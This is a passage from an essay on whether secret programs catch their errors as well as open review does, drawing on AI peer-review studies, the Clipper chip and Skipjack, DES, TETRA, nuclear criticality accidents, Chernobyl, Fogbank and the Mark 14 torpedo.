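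An average reviewer therefore had about a 29 percent chance of finding any given major error. By the formula, two reviewers would find about 49 percent of the errors and three about 64 percent. The true figures would be lower because some errors were much harder to see than others. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of randomly assigning patients to treatments, which more than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper had noticed.

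Reviewers also differed a great deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper it describes from the experiment. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were much better than others, or tried much harder, so a project that can choose its reviewers well may gain more from that than from adding people.

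These results weaken a simple contrast between open and secret science. Before publication, a journal usually relies on an editor and two or three readers, so a classified laboratory that shows each report to three capable colleagues gets about as much review. The difference comes after publication, when the journal's paper reaches people the editor would not have thought to ask.

Many errors survive peer review even in open research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to examine 2,500 papers that had passed review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, just over half of them in mathematics or formulas. Some of the others were minor, such as wrong cross-references, so the average doesn't show how many papers reached wrong conclusions. Because the papers were published, the researchers could check them years later without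 asking anyone's permission.

A secret laboratory could run AI reviewers on its own secure computers, which would make readers easy to add. Their value would then depend on how much they differ from one another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems, some of which were the same model with different settings. Together the systems caught 93 errors, while the best caught 71 and the worst caught 30. When Litvak ran the same general-purpose models three times on each paper, the extra runs found nothing new. By the formula, ten runs of one model would count as roughly one reviewer, and a mixture of models would count as several.

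The mixture still missed far more errors than it would have if the eleven systems had missed them independently. In that case, at the rates Litvak measured, there would have been less than a 2 percent chance that even one of the 100 errors escaped every system, but seven did. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should have noticed, such as a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Reviewers working under need-to-know often receive documents with the supporting detail removed, so trouble noticing omissions would be a particular handicap there.

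In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested how well twelve AI systems found them. Some of the errors misreported the findings of a cited paper. In astrophysics, the one system that always had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47 percent of these, and no other system caught more than 27 percent. That system had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned the literature. A reviewer who can't see the data behind a classified conclusion may likewise do well on familiar subjects and badly on unfamiliar ones.

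### The Clipper chip

Cryptography allows a closer comparison than medicine or software, because governments have designed ciphers in secret and outsiders have later attacked the same designs. A cipher scrambles a message with a key. Designers make the key long enough that trying every possible key is hopeless, so reviewers look for a faster attack.

In April 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decode them with a court order. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret. To reassure the public, the government invited eleven outside experts to study Skipjack under clearance, but six declined. In July the other five reported in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut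 for breaking the cipher.

They acknowledged that they had reached that view after two three-day meetings and some work in between. A full evaluation would have taken many years of labor, so they mostly reviewed how the NSA had tested the cipher and added some tests of their own, which NSA staff helped program and run. The agency told them that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack and that many had spent at least a year on it. The five also had ties to the project or its field. David Maher was working on the AT&T telephone that would use the chip, and Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team that developed an earlier government cipher. In terms of the formula, the panel added few reviewers to the NSA's dozens, and its members depended heavily on the agency's own account.

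The panel drew conclusions only about the cipher. NSA staff had briefed its members on the part of the chip that gave the police access, but the panel left the system as a whole for a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the police-access part.

Blaze had no access to the secret design. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that the NSA invited him to its headquarters after he and a colleague posted a fair summary of the system online. He came home with samples of a new encryption card that used the same police-access mechanism, and with permission to publish whatever he found. He asked what stopped someone from using the cipher without giving the police access, while most critics at the time were asking whether the government could be trusted with the keys or whether Skipjack was sound.

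At the start of each encrypted conversation, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. It held the chip's serial number, the key for that conversation encrypted under a second key that the government could obtain, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decode anything until it had a valid block. But it didn't have the sender's second key, so it couldn't check whether the conversation key inside the block was genuine. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values.

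A cheating user could feed random blocks to a Clipper chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,536 tries. Blaze called this "a very low barrier even in 1993." The user could then send that block to an ordinary Clipper phone and have a normal encrypted conversation. Police who intercepted the block would find nothing useful in it.

The panel's first reason for keeping Skipjack secret was that disclosure would let people build devices that used the cipher without police access. Blaze achieved much the same result while Skipjack was still secret by sending inputs to the card and watching which ones it accepted.

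NIST (1994), the federal standards agency that had organized the review, replied that Clipper still met its basic design objective because it gave users secure communications and let the police benefit from lawful wiretaps. The designers may have known how short the checksum was and judged that few criminals would bother to exploit it. Blaze thought the scheme would have failed even with a sound checksum, because its expensive chip had to compete with cheap software and its large store of keys would be a target for thieves.

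More reviewers of the same kind might not have found the checksum problem. The NSA's evaluators had been told to break the cipher, and the outside panel reported only on the cipher, while Blaze was free to choose a different question. But he is an awkward example for critics of secrecy, because he could do the work only after the NSA invited him, in effect adding a reviewer with no clearance or assigned task.

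### Skipjack in the open

The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on June 24, 1998. The next day, five Israeli cryptographers posted their first comments on it (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998, *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*). By July 2 they had an attack on a slightly altered version. Skipjack combines data 320 times with a simple operation called XOR. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) showed that with three of these operations removed, a personal computer could find the key in seconds. The group concluded that Skipjack lacked "a conservative design with a large margin of safety."

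They soon had a stronger result on the original operations. Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005; first presented in 1999) described an attack that works if either the first or the last round is missing. The attack uses a change in the input that can never lead to a certain change in the data 24 rounds later. If a trial key implies that this impossible change has happened, the key must be wrong. The attacker discards about seven keys in eight this way, then tries the rest.

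The attack still takes about a quarter as long as trying every key, so it was never a practical threat. It also fails against the full cipher, where the discarding takes longer than trying every key. The NSA's evaluators had said there was no shortcut, and years of outside work did not find one, so the panel's main conclusion held up.

Outsiders did learn how close Skipjack came to having a flaw. The panel had written that the NSA had explored all known methods of attack, and the panel had also run its own tests of the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, the family that includes this attack. According to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, a Wikipedia article, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier speculated that the agency hadn't known about the new variant. It is also possible that the agency knew exactly how much margin it had and saw no need to add more rounds. Skipjack's designers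 have not publicly settled the question.

Open reviewers also made mistakes on Skipjack. A second group, Lars Knudsen, Matt Robshaw and David Wagner, studied the cipher at the same time and exchanged ideas with the first. Their results included an attack on 28 rounds. In 2001 Louis Granboulan found a problem in it, and Biham and colleagues marked the attack as not working in their own table. The mistaken claim had lasted about two years, and anyone relying on it could then find the correction.

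### Weaknesses that insiders already knew

Secret reviewers sometimes know about a weakness long before outsiders do. What happens next depends on whether they want to fix it.

Police forces, ambulance services and some infrastructure companies in many countries use radios built to TETRA, a European standard from the 1990s. The standards body, ETSI, gave the encryption methods only to manufacturers and others who signed nondisclosure agreements. This was commercial secrecy, not classification, but it also kept out independent reviewers. In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, published the methods after extracting them from a radio. One of the ciphers, TEA1, had an undisclosed step that reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes.

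The closed group that designed the cipher almost certainly knew about this weakness, since ETSI said that export rules had limited the cipher's strength, but many buyers of the radios did not know. The researchers also found what looks like an ordinary mistake. The radios trusted an unauthenticated time signal from the network, so an attacker who forged it could make them reuse old encryption and expose their messages. Both problems had lasted for more than twenty years. Later in 2023, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

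The American Data Encryption Standard (DES) fared better. IBM developed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. DES relies on eight small lookup tables, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the differences pass through the cipher's rounds. The method broke several ciphers, but DES held up remarkably well, and small changes to its tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explained why. The team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasoning secret to avoid teaching the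 technique to other countries.

The secret reviewers were therefore at least sixteen years ahead of the open field and used their lead to protect the public, but their knowledge had limits. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different method, linear cryptanalysis, which needs fewer messages to break DES. The tables protect much less well against this method, so the designers had apparently not guarded against it.

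The NSA had persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough for DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key in roughly a day. In 1998 a privacy group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Outside critics could object early because the key length was public.

The NSA's record with a hash function is just as good. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can produce two messages with the same fingerprint. The government published the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm, now known as SHA-0, in 1993. In 1995 it replaced the algorithm with SHA-1, which added a single step, and explained only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux showed how to find two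 matching messages in SHA-0 about 500,000 times faster than by brute force. Their attack did not work on SHA-1, and outsiders didn't publish an attack of that kind on the full SHA-1 until 2005.

### Why secret review worked for some ciphers

| Weakness | Did secret reviewers know? | When outsiders published it | Fixed before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, differential cryptanalysis | Yes, by 1974 | 1990 | Yes, in the original design |
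| SHA-0 | Yes, by 1995 | 1998 | Yes |
| Clipper's 16-bit checksum | Unclear | 1994 | No |
| Skipjack's thin margin | Unclear | 1998 | The full cipher held |
| TETRA's 32-bit key | Yes, from the start | 2023 | No |
| TETRA's time signal | Apparently not | 2023 | No |

Secret review worked best when insiders included most of the experts, as in the Manhattan Project. In 1974 very few people outside governments and a handful of companies studied ciphers seriously, so IBM and the NSA together had more reviewers than the rest of the world, and probably better ones. As universities took up the subject, the insiders' known lead shrank from sixteen years for differential cryptanalysis to three for SHA-0. By 1998 outsiders were attacking Skipjack with a variant of differential cryptanalysis that the NSA may not have known. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the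 detection formula.

The kind of flaw also mattered. The weaknesses in DES and SHA-0 lay in the mathematical core of the design, where the NSA had specialists whose job was to look for them. The Clipper and time-signal flaws lay in how the parts of a system worked together, and finding them took someone who asked an unexpected question. As in the example of the rare specialty, a closed group can hire for the flaws it anticipates, but in these cases the flaws it hadn't anticipated came to light when outsiders got hold of the equipment.

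Expertise did not improve TEA1 because the people who understood its short key had a reason to keep quiet. With DES and SHA-0, the government wanted its own agencies and American businesses to have strong protection, at least against these attacks. Although the NSA kept its reasoning secret, the government published both algorithms, so the better designs reached everyone who used the standards. A program whose results are also secret has a harder task, because it must get corrections to every user despite need-to-know rules and compartments.

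These cases can't tell us how often secret review and open review catch errors. Outsiders can only attack designs they obtain, and in 2011 Blaze believed that Skipjack was the only cipher of its type that the NSA had ever released. The NSA may have caught or missed many flaws in its classified ciphers. Outsiders learned of the early work on DES only because Coppersmith described it.

More recently, the NSA released another cipher, ARADI, without explaining why it chose the design. In *Improved Key-recovery Attacks on ARADI*, Dunkelman and Ghosh (2025) extended key-recovery attacks to 12 of its 16 rounds, two more than anyone before them. They could test the cipher because the NSA had published it, but they had to work out its strengths for themselves, as the first outside critics of DES had done.

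Even when the secret reviewers were right, their silence harmed other people. IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis for thirteen years when engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987. Soon after Biham and Shamir made the technique public, they used it to break FEAL's eight-round version. The secrecy was partly meant to keep foreign designers ignorant, as it had been when American physicists withheld their measurements of graphite, but it also left American companies and universities designing their own ciphers unaware of the danger.

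## How compartments keep known hazards from the people exposed

NTT's engineers lost a cipher because others kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. In nuclear work, similar secrecy has endangered lives because the people who understood a hazard and those exposed to it worked for different organizations or had different clearances. Quist counted this among the drawbacks of classification, since decision makers err when need-to-know or clearance rules keep relevant information from them.

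Known hazards ought to be the easiest errors to correct, because someone has already found the problem. The warning still has to reach a person who can act, and then everyone at risk, which are the last two of the five steps from a mistake to its correction. Secrecy can block both steps, but so can haste, bad records, or a manager's confidence that the worst will never happen.

### Oak Ridge during the war

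The Manhattan Project designed its bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which meant raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. The army kept information from passing between the two sites, and most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what the plant was for.

The physicists at Los Alamos knew how enriched uranium could kill people in a factory. If enough uranium-235 is close together, so few neutrons escape that a chain reaction sustains itself. The uranium is then *critical*, and anyone nearby can receive a fatal dose of radiation within seconds. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal goes critical at about 50 kilograms. Water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235, so less than one kilogram dissolved in water can go critical.

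In a 1975 lecture, Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, described how this knowledge reached Oak Ridge. Los Alamos was having trouble measuring uranium samples, so Emilio Segrè, a senior colleague, wanted to visit the plant. The army objected but finally let him go. There Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched. The workers saw no reason to handle it differently.

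The army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and they felt safe because they reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a smaller amount of uranium to sustain a chain reaction.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then had Segrè survey the whole plant while two groups calculated how much uranium could safely collect in solutions and in dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. If the army would not let him explain them, Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the hazard worked. The officer in charge thought it over for a few minutes and agreed, and the engineers changed the design.

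Secrecy was the main obstacle. The army had forbidden the exchange, and the engineers could fix the problem once the army relented. The evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests, because it rests largely on what one participant, a gifted storyteller, remembered thirty years later. No one can know whether workers would have died if the problem had not been fixed. Still, the discovery depended on luck, because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about something else.

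### Twenty-two accidents in processing plants

Oak Ridge had its first accidental nuclear chain reaction during the processing of fissile material in June 1958. The Soviet Union had already had three, but American specialists could not have read about them.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written by a team of three Americans and three Russians, collected all the known cases. It described 22 accidents in plants that process uranium or plutonium, which together killed nine people, and 38 in research reactors and experiments. The previous edition, from 1989, had covered only eight of the plant accidents, seven American and one British. For the 13 Soviet and Russian plant accidents, the team relied on original notes and interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge.

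The earliest of these accidents happened on March 15, 1953, at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. Written rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required some vessels to stay empty, but the staff were ignoring both. That day two operators planned to move 624 grams into a vessel that the log listed as empty. Someone had already put five liters of plutonium solution in it without recording the transfer, so the vessel ended up holding 842 grams. Investigators later estimated that 825 grams would go critical in almost the same volume.

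The operator beside the vessel saw the solution foam and felt the vessel was hot. Neither man had training in criticality, and the building had no alarm. They sent the solution back, diluted it, divided it between two other vessels and finished their shift without telling anyone. The operator who had stood beside the vessel fell ill two days later and eventually lost both legs. The plant began to investigate when he fell ill.

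Somebody at Mayak understood the hazard by 1953, since the plant had a mass limit and a physicist who worked part time on criticality, but in 1957 the operators still had no training. In April of that year, one of them was filtering uranium when the filter bulged and ejected some of its contents, which he gathered up by hand and put back. He died twelve days later, and five others in the room fell ill with radiation sickness. Each batch was supposed to contain less than 800 grams of uranium, but just over three kilograms of uranium-235 had built up in a vessel that was hard to see into. Two months before the accident, managers had replaced the routine mechanical cleaning with an acid flush.

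This time the plant improved its training and added a radiation meter. It also began its own experiments to measure how much uranium solution would go critical in vessels of different sizes, because Soviet physicists had relied on calculation and had no directly applicable experimental results. On January 2, 1958, the experimenters finished a measurement and decided to skip the slow procedure for draining the tank. Three of them lifted it to pour out the rest of the solution. The solution went critical because their bodies reflected neutrons back into it and its shape changed as the tank moved. All three died within six days. A fourth experimenter, standing two and a half meters away, later went blind. The plant ended the experiments.

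The people who died at Mayak in 1958 were the plant's own specialists, so nobody had kept the hazard from them. Secrecy may still have contributed, because the United States and the Soviet Union guarded their nuclear work from each other. American laboratories had been doing similar experiments since the 1940s and had had several accidents of their own. Mayak's staff were repeating dangerous work partly because they lacked data that physicists elsewhere had.

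Counting the plant accidents in McLaughlin and colleagues' list by period gives a less tidy picture of secrecy's role.

| Period | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958–1964 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1965–1970 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1971–1980 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1981–1999 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Soviet plants had nearly twice as many accidents as American ones overall, but the two countries had equal numbers from 1958 to 1964, when most of the accidents occurred. These counts don't show whose plants were safer, because they don't account for how much material each country processed.

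In both the June 1958 accident at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and the first accident at Mayak, in 1953, solution was somewhere that the written record did not show. After an inventory, one wing of Y-12 restarted before another, and uranium solution leaked through a valve into equipment that the second wing's staff had just cleaned. A night supervisor noticed some of the leak and had a valve closed. Accounts conflict on whether he told the man who relieved him, and nobody logged it. The day shift began testing the equipment with water, and solution ended up in a drum meant for water and went critical. Seven people received significant doses. Had the Soviet Union published its accident, American managers might have paid more attention to unrecorded leaks. But the supervisor and his replacement worked in the same wing and were free to discuss the leak, so the lapse at Y-12 had nothing to do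 with classification.

McLaughlin and colleagues blame the first three Mayak accidents on broken limits, missing records, absent training and vessels of a shape that made criticality possible, not on secrecy. Mayak had four more accidents by the end of 1968. Secrecy between sites does not easily explain these, since the managers knew what had happened at their own plant. Managers and physicists had knowledge that did not reach the operators. A culture of secrecy may make it easier to leave operators ignorant, though haste and indifference also make it easier.

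Hugh Paxton, who had worked near the early experiments at Los Alamos, argued for sharing in the foreword to the review. He wrote that colleagues circulated accounts of their accidents to discourage others from repeating them, and that after a serious accident at the Los Alamos plant, "publication brought out obscure causes." According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the last American accident was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. The society attributes the improvement to shared lessons, common standards, better design, more rigorous hazard assessment and closer oversight.

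Nobody has separated the effect of sharing from that of other factors. The first edition of the review came out in 1967, three years after the main run of American accidents had ended, so it cannot have caused the improvement, although earlier reports of single accidents may have helped. The 1999 accident also shows that publication is not enough by itself. Workers at a commercial fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, departed from the approved procedure and poured too much uranium solution into a tank. Specialists had been publishing the relevant lessons for more than thirty years, but the company had taught its workers very little about them.

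### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

There was a much longer record of warnings about the Soviet RBMK reactor. Its designers knew about several of its faults for years before an RBMK at Chernobyl, Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) is the fullest account. In it, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings and printed two Soviet reports, one of them from a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator had set up under N. A. Shteynberg.

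An RBMK reactor uses graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when more of it boils into steam, more neutrons are left to split uranium. This can raise the power, which produces more steam. Designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would shut the reactor down. But measurements at Leningrad's first RBMK, beginning in 1973, showed the steam effect growing dangerously as the fuel aged and staff removed extra neutron absorbers. Calculations from 1980 onward indicated that losing all the water would increase reactivity by about five times the amount that makes a chain reaction too fast to control.

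The control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, had a separate fault. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and for the first few seconds an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power.

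#### The withheld cause of the Leningrad accident

On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel broke in Leningrad's first RBMK unit and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building had developed the reactor and also ran the nuclear weapons program. It appointed a commission whose members understood that the design was to blame. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission later found that nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMK plants the real cause.

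Operators did receive a new rule to keep a minimum *reactivity margin*, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption still inside the core, and to shut down the reactor if it fell below 15 rods. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limit was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, which the operating manual did not mention. Later studies found that with a margin of about 30 rods the shutdown system slowed the reaction strongly, but with seven it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

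#### A warning that did arrive

Startup tests of a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4 exposed the rod fault in late 1983. That December, the Kurchatov Institute wrote that triggering the emergency system under some conditions might increase the reaction, and that more analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

On February 2, 1984, the design institute wrote to all the RBMK plants, including Chernobyl, so the warning did reach other organizations. But the letter was unlikely to frighten anyone, because it presented the effect as a known phenomenon and reported increases no larger than 3 percent of what would make a reaction uncontrollable, and none when all the rods dropped together. The designers proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core.

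Nobody put this limit into the operating rules. Shteynberg's commission calculated that the limit would in any case have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum. The designers also promised changes to the rods but did not make them. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the view that the dangerous conditions would never occur was apparently widespread. The Defense Science Board had warned the Pentagon in 1970 that secrecy about a weakness must not keep people from fixing it, but in the Soviet case nobody fixed the weakness even though the plants had been told about it.

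#### The accident and the official story

On the night of the accident, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Shortly after midnight the reactor's heat output fell to about 30 megawatts, 1 percent of full power. The operators raised rods to bring it back to 200 megawatts and ran the test there, although the plan called for 700 or more. Specialists later calculated from the computer's tape that the margin had fallen to eight rods. The operators did not have this figure. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to work out the margin, and its instruments were about 50 meters from the control desk.

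The test began at 1:23:04. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that Shteynberg's commission could not establish. Three seconds later alarms signaled that power was rising dangerously fast, and within a few more seconds the reactor was breaking apart. The commission concluded that pressing the button had set off the accident, but the IAEA's advisers thought that steam might have begun the surge and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor."

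Within five days of the Chernobyl accident, V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, told its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design was at fault. Volkov soon wrote to the country's leaders as well. In June a council under Aleksandrov attributed the accident entirely to staff errors. Aleksandrov could have acted on Volkov's objection, but his own institute had supervised the reactor's science.

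That August a Soviet delegation told foreign experts in Vienna that the staff had broken an improbable series of rules. The delegation did not mention the rod fault, and the IAEA's advisers accepted the explanation as plausible. Other analysts tried to reproduce the explosion from the incomplete published data, and some found that steam alone could hardly account for such a fast rise in power. They looked for another mechanism and within about a year had proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 1992 that their first report would have been different if they had known about the rods.

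They also withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The accident led engineers to correct the reactors quickly. Within six weeks the authorities announced extra absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a limit that kept rods 1.2 meters inside the core. Later changes removed the column of water under the graphite and added 24 rods that could stop the reaction in under two and a half seconds. Shteynberg's commission observed that engineers had proposed several of these measures before 1986.

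#### How much of this was secrecy

Soviet secrecy mattered most after the accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1986. After Leningrad, operators were told to keep a minimum reactivity margin but not why, which made the rule easier to break. On the day before the explosion, the Chernobyl staff ran the reactor below that margin for more than six hours. The commission assumed that the breach was deliberate. The staff might have acted differently had they known that the shutdown button would work safely only if they kept the margin.

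The IAEA's advisers listed poor exchange of safety information, between plants and between operators and designers, as a contributing factor in the Chernobyl accident, but they did not list secrecy. They placed more weight on a design that broke Soviet safety rules, a weak regulator and pressure to produce electricity. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor. Several organizations shared control, and none was fully responsible for a plant's safety.

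The operators also had some of the relevant facts. Physicists had measured the growing steam effect at Chernobyl's first two units, and the 1984 letter described the rod fault to the whole industry. The advisers thought a proper independent review would surely have exposed the design's deficiencies, and they were probably right. But by early 1984 these deficiencies were already known. RBMK plants lacked someone outside the designers' chain of command who had read the Kurchatov Institute's warning and could order a reactor to stop. Publication might have created pressure to act, since foreign engineers would have found a shutdown system that could raise power intolerable.

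### Fogbank

At Oak Ridge and Chernobyl, someone had the knowledge that the people exposed lacked. In contrast, the makers of Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, lost knowledge that they had never fully understood. Fogbank is a code name, and the government has not disclosed what the material is made of or what it does.

Workers at the Y-12 plant produced Fogbank until 1989, and then the production line closed. About a decade later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead, and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.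 Problems with Fogbank helped delay the program by about a year and cost roughly $69 million to overcome.

In an account published the same year, Los Alamos explained that the new plant had followed the historical process but got inconsistent results. Investigators eventually found that one of the raw materials had once contained an impurity that the finished product needed and that modern purification removed. The original workers had made good Fogbank without knowing that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down, and the old instructions alone would not have been enough.

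The auditors blamed the records and the retirements, which seem to be the main causes. Classification did not stop anyone from keeping a detailed secret file, and companies with no government secrets also lose manufacturing skills when they close a production line. Secrecy probably made the loss harder to repair, since a single plant made the material for a single customer. An ordinary industrial material would have had competing manufacturers, published studies, and academic chemists who had tried purer ingredients and seen the results. The NNSA had only its own files, a few former employees, and the laboratories it paid to investigate, though they recovered the process without outside help.

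## How secret programs judge their own results

In the nuclear accidents, somebody usually understood the danger but did not pass the knowledge on. A secret program can also go for years without learning that its product does not work. The people who run it often choose the tests, interpret the readings and write the summaries for senior officials. Researchers who publish openly do this too, but their rivals can repeat the tests and publish a different interpretation. An official who doubts a secret result usually has to ask the people who produced it.

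### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep, sometimes exploded too early and often failed to explode when it hit a ship. The Navy took 21 months after Pearl Harbor to repair all three faults, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the Navy's weapons, puts part of the blame on secrecy. It says the Navy had made such a "fetich" of security that precautions against spying on a device "actually hid its defects from those who made the regulations." The evidence supports this explanation for one of the three faults and only weakly for the others.

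The secret part of the torpedo was the Mark 6 exploder. By the 1920s navies were protecting the sides of their warships with armor and extra compartments, but an explosion under the keel could still break a ship in two. In 1922 the bureau asked its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, for an exploder that would sense how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field and go off as the torpedo passed underneath. From 1923 Newport had a monopoly on developing and producing American torpedoes, so the station that designed the exploder also built and tested it.

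Newport held only one destructive test of the new magnetic exploder before the war, firing live torpedoes at an old submarine in May 1926. According to the official history, the first shot sank it. But Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that the first torpedo passed under the submarine without exploding and the second broke it in two. One success in two shots is statistically consistent with almost any reliability from 1 to 99 percent.

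The Navy did test the device in gentler ways. Matthews describes a secret trial at the equator in the early 1930s to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*. In fleet-style tests, an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox 2017) reports that the Navy counted a test as a success because the torpedo had passed under the ship. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep would also have passed this test.

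Few people outside Newport could have noticed the weakness of these tests. The fleet did not know that the Mark 6 existed and received a look-alike, the Mark 5, which lacked the magnetic part. Newport's staff wrote a manual for the Mark 6 exploder and locked it in a safe. Most of the people working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of its purpose, while a small group assembled and tested it in seclusion.

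In 1939, Newport told the bureau that the exploder was going off early and that nobody could explain why. The bureau sent a physicist, who worked on it with assistants for about a week and achieved more than Newport had in years of isolated work. He found four causes and reported that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate, and it did not begin issuing the exploder to the fleet until the summer of 1941.

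#### Faults that hid one another

Wartime crews discovered the depth problem first. A torpedo can control its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises with depth. But water speeds up as it flows past a torpedo's tapering tail, which lowers the pressure there. Newport had moved the depth gear toward the tail, so the gear registered the pressure of shallower water and the rudders steered the torpedo too deep. According to a history of American torpedoes published by the Naval Submarine League, the error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

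Newport's staff checked the depth of test torpedoes with a recorder in the practice head, which measured pressure, as the torpedo's depth control did. The recorder happened to sit where the flow of water reduced the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth control, so both gave nearly the same wrong depth. Checking the recorder in still water would not have revealed the error, which appeared only in moving water. The practice heads were also lighter than live warheads, so test torpedoes ran shallower than real ones. The staff sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which show the true depth, but when the nets and the recorder showed different depths, they trusted the recorder.

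They also had warnings from the fleet. In 1938 a destroyer command in California found that half its practice torpedoes had malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their heads after runs in water 90 feet deep. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the bureau did not notify the submarine force as a whole until April 1942.

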